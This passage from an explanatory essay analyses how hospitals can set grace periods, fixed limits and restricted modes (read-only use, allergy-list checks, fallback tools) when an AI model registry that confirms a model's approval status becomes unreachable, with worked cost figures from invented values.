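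The ratio also depends on who would gain from cutting a model's connection to keep it running. Few people have a reason to do this to a hospital's discharge-summary tool. But a company renting out a forbidden model, or an owner who profits from an agent's trades, may have both a reason to do it and control of the network.

### What the formulas leave out

Nobody knows r for AI models, because no general registry has existed long enough to count the changes. It is unlikely to be constant, since surprises are probably more common with a new model than with one that hospitals have used for a year. The US government, for example, ordered restrictions on Fable 5 three days after its release. A hospital could use a higher r for a model's first months, which would shorten the grace period. Doubling r would cut it from 88 hours to 44.

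Most outages in the responder study lasted a couple of hours, so if a registry hasn't responded for two days, something unusual has probably happened. The formula doesn't account for this because it uses the same ratio however long the outage lasts. A hospital could account for it by setting a fixed limit, such as DNS's three days, that applies even when the calculated period is longer.

The formula works better for mistakes that someone can correct the next day, such as a badly worded letter, than for harms that can't be undone. It would let the hospital trade a small chance of a patient's death against doctors' time, and the answer would depend on the value the hospital assigned to the death. For a model that prescribes drugs without review, the hospital could instead refuse to act on an unconfirmed status and accept the extra work for doctors.

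A registry failure may also make many hospitals stop using a tool at once. One hospital without its drafting tool can borrow staff or send patients elsewhere, but 500 hospitals that lose the same tool together cannot. The cost of stopping then rises for each hospital, and the formula gives a longer grace period. The hospitals that depend most on a tool would therefore have the weakest safeguard against it. The remedy is to make stopping cheaper in advance. A good manual procedure that cut s from $100 to $10 an hour would reduce the grace period to about nine hours.

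A registry can also be overloaded as it recovers from an outage. Lawrence and colleagues warn that very short refresh times could overload DNS servers as clients rush to get new data. If 5,000 waiting hospitals all queried a registry in the same second, they might bring it down again. If the same queries were spread randomly over 8 minutes, they would arrive at about ten a second.

### Between full use and a full stop

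The hospital can restrict the tool instead of switching it off. Rivest's probable phase is an early version of this idea.

One restriction is read-only use. The hospital's ordering agent could look up stock and prepare an order, but not send it. For discharge summaries, the model could show a draft without filing it in the patient's record. This prevents direct changes, but a clinician can still act on a misleading draft.

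Human approval helps only if the reviewer is likely to notice the fault. In the hospital example, a clinician already reads every draft, so a further approval step would add little, and missing information is hard to spot by reading. The hospital could instead require the clinician to compare each draft with the patient's allergy list, which takes longer but checks for a specific danger.

A fallback model is useful if the hospital has already tested it for the same task. But if both models depend on the same registry, an outage makes both records stale. The fallback should have a current record from another source, or a long enough history to justify a lower r. A plain template that copies the allergy list from the patient's file avoids this problem because it uses no AI model.

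The hospital can use the same method to decide when to move from one step to the next. Suppose the allergy comparison costs $20 an hour in extra work and cuts the harm of using a bad model from $5,000 to $1,000 an hour. The hospital should choose the option with the lowest expected cost at the time. The times below are measured from the last good answer.

| | Failure unrelated to the status | Failure 500 times likelier if the status is bad |
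|---|---|---|
| Start comparing every draft with the allergy list | After about 22 hours | After about 3 minutes |
| Stop drafting | After about 15 days | After about 46 minutes |

With the extra comparison available, the hospital restricts the tool much earlier than 88 hours, when it would otherwise have stopped, and can keep a limited service for longer. The 15 days come only from the invented values, and a fixed limit should cut them short. If blocking is a real possibility, the three minutes mean that the hospital should start the comparison at the first failed check.

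A restricted mode is therefore a sensible default when a model was recently approved but the hospital can't confirm its current status. After an ordinary outage, the software can lift the restriction as soon as it receives a fresh "approved" status. If the hospital stopped using the model because it suspected that the checks were being blocked, a person should first find out why they failed.
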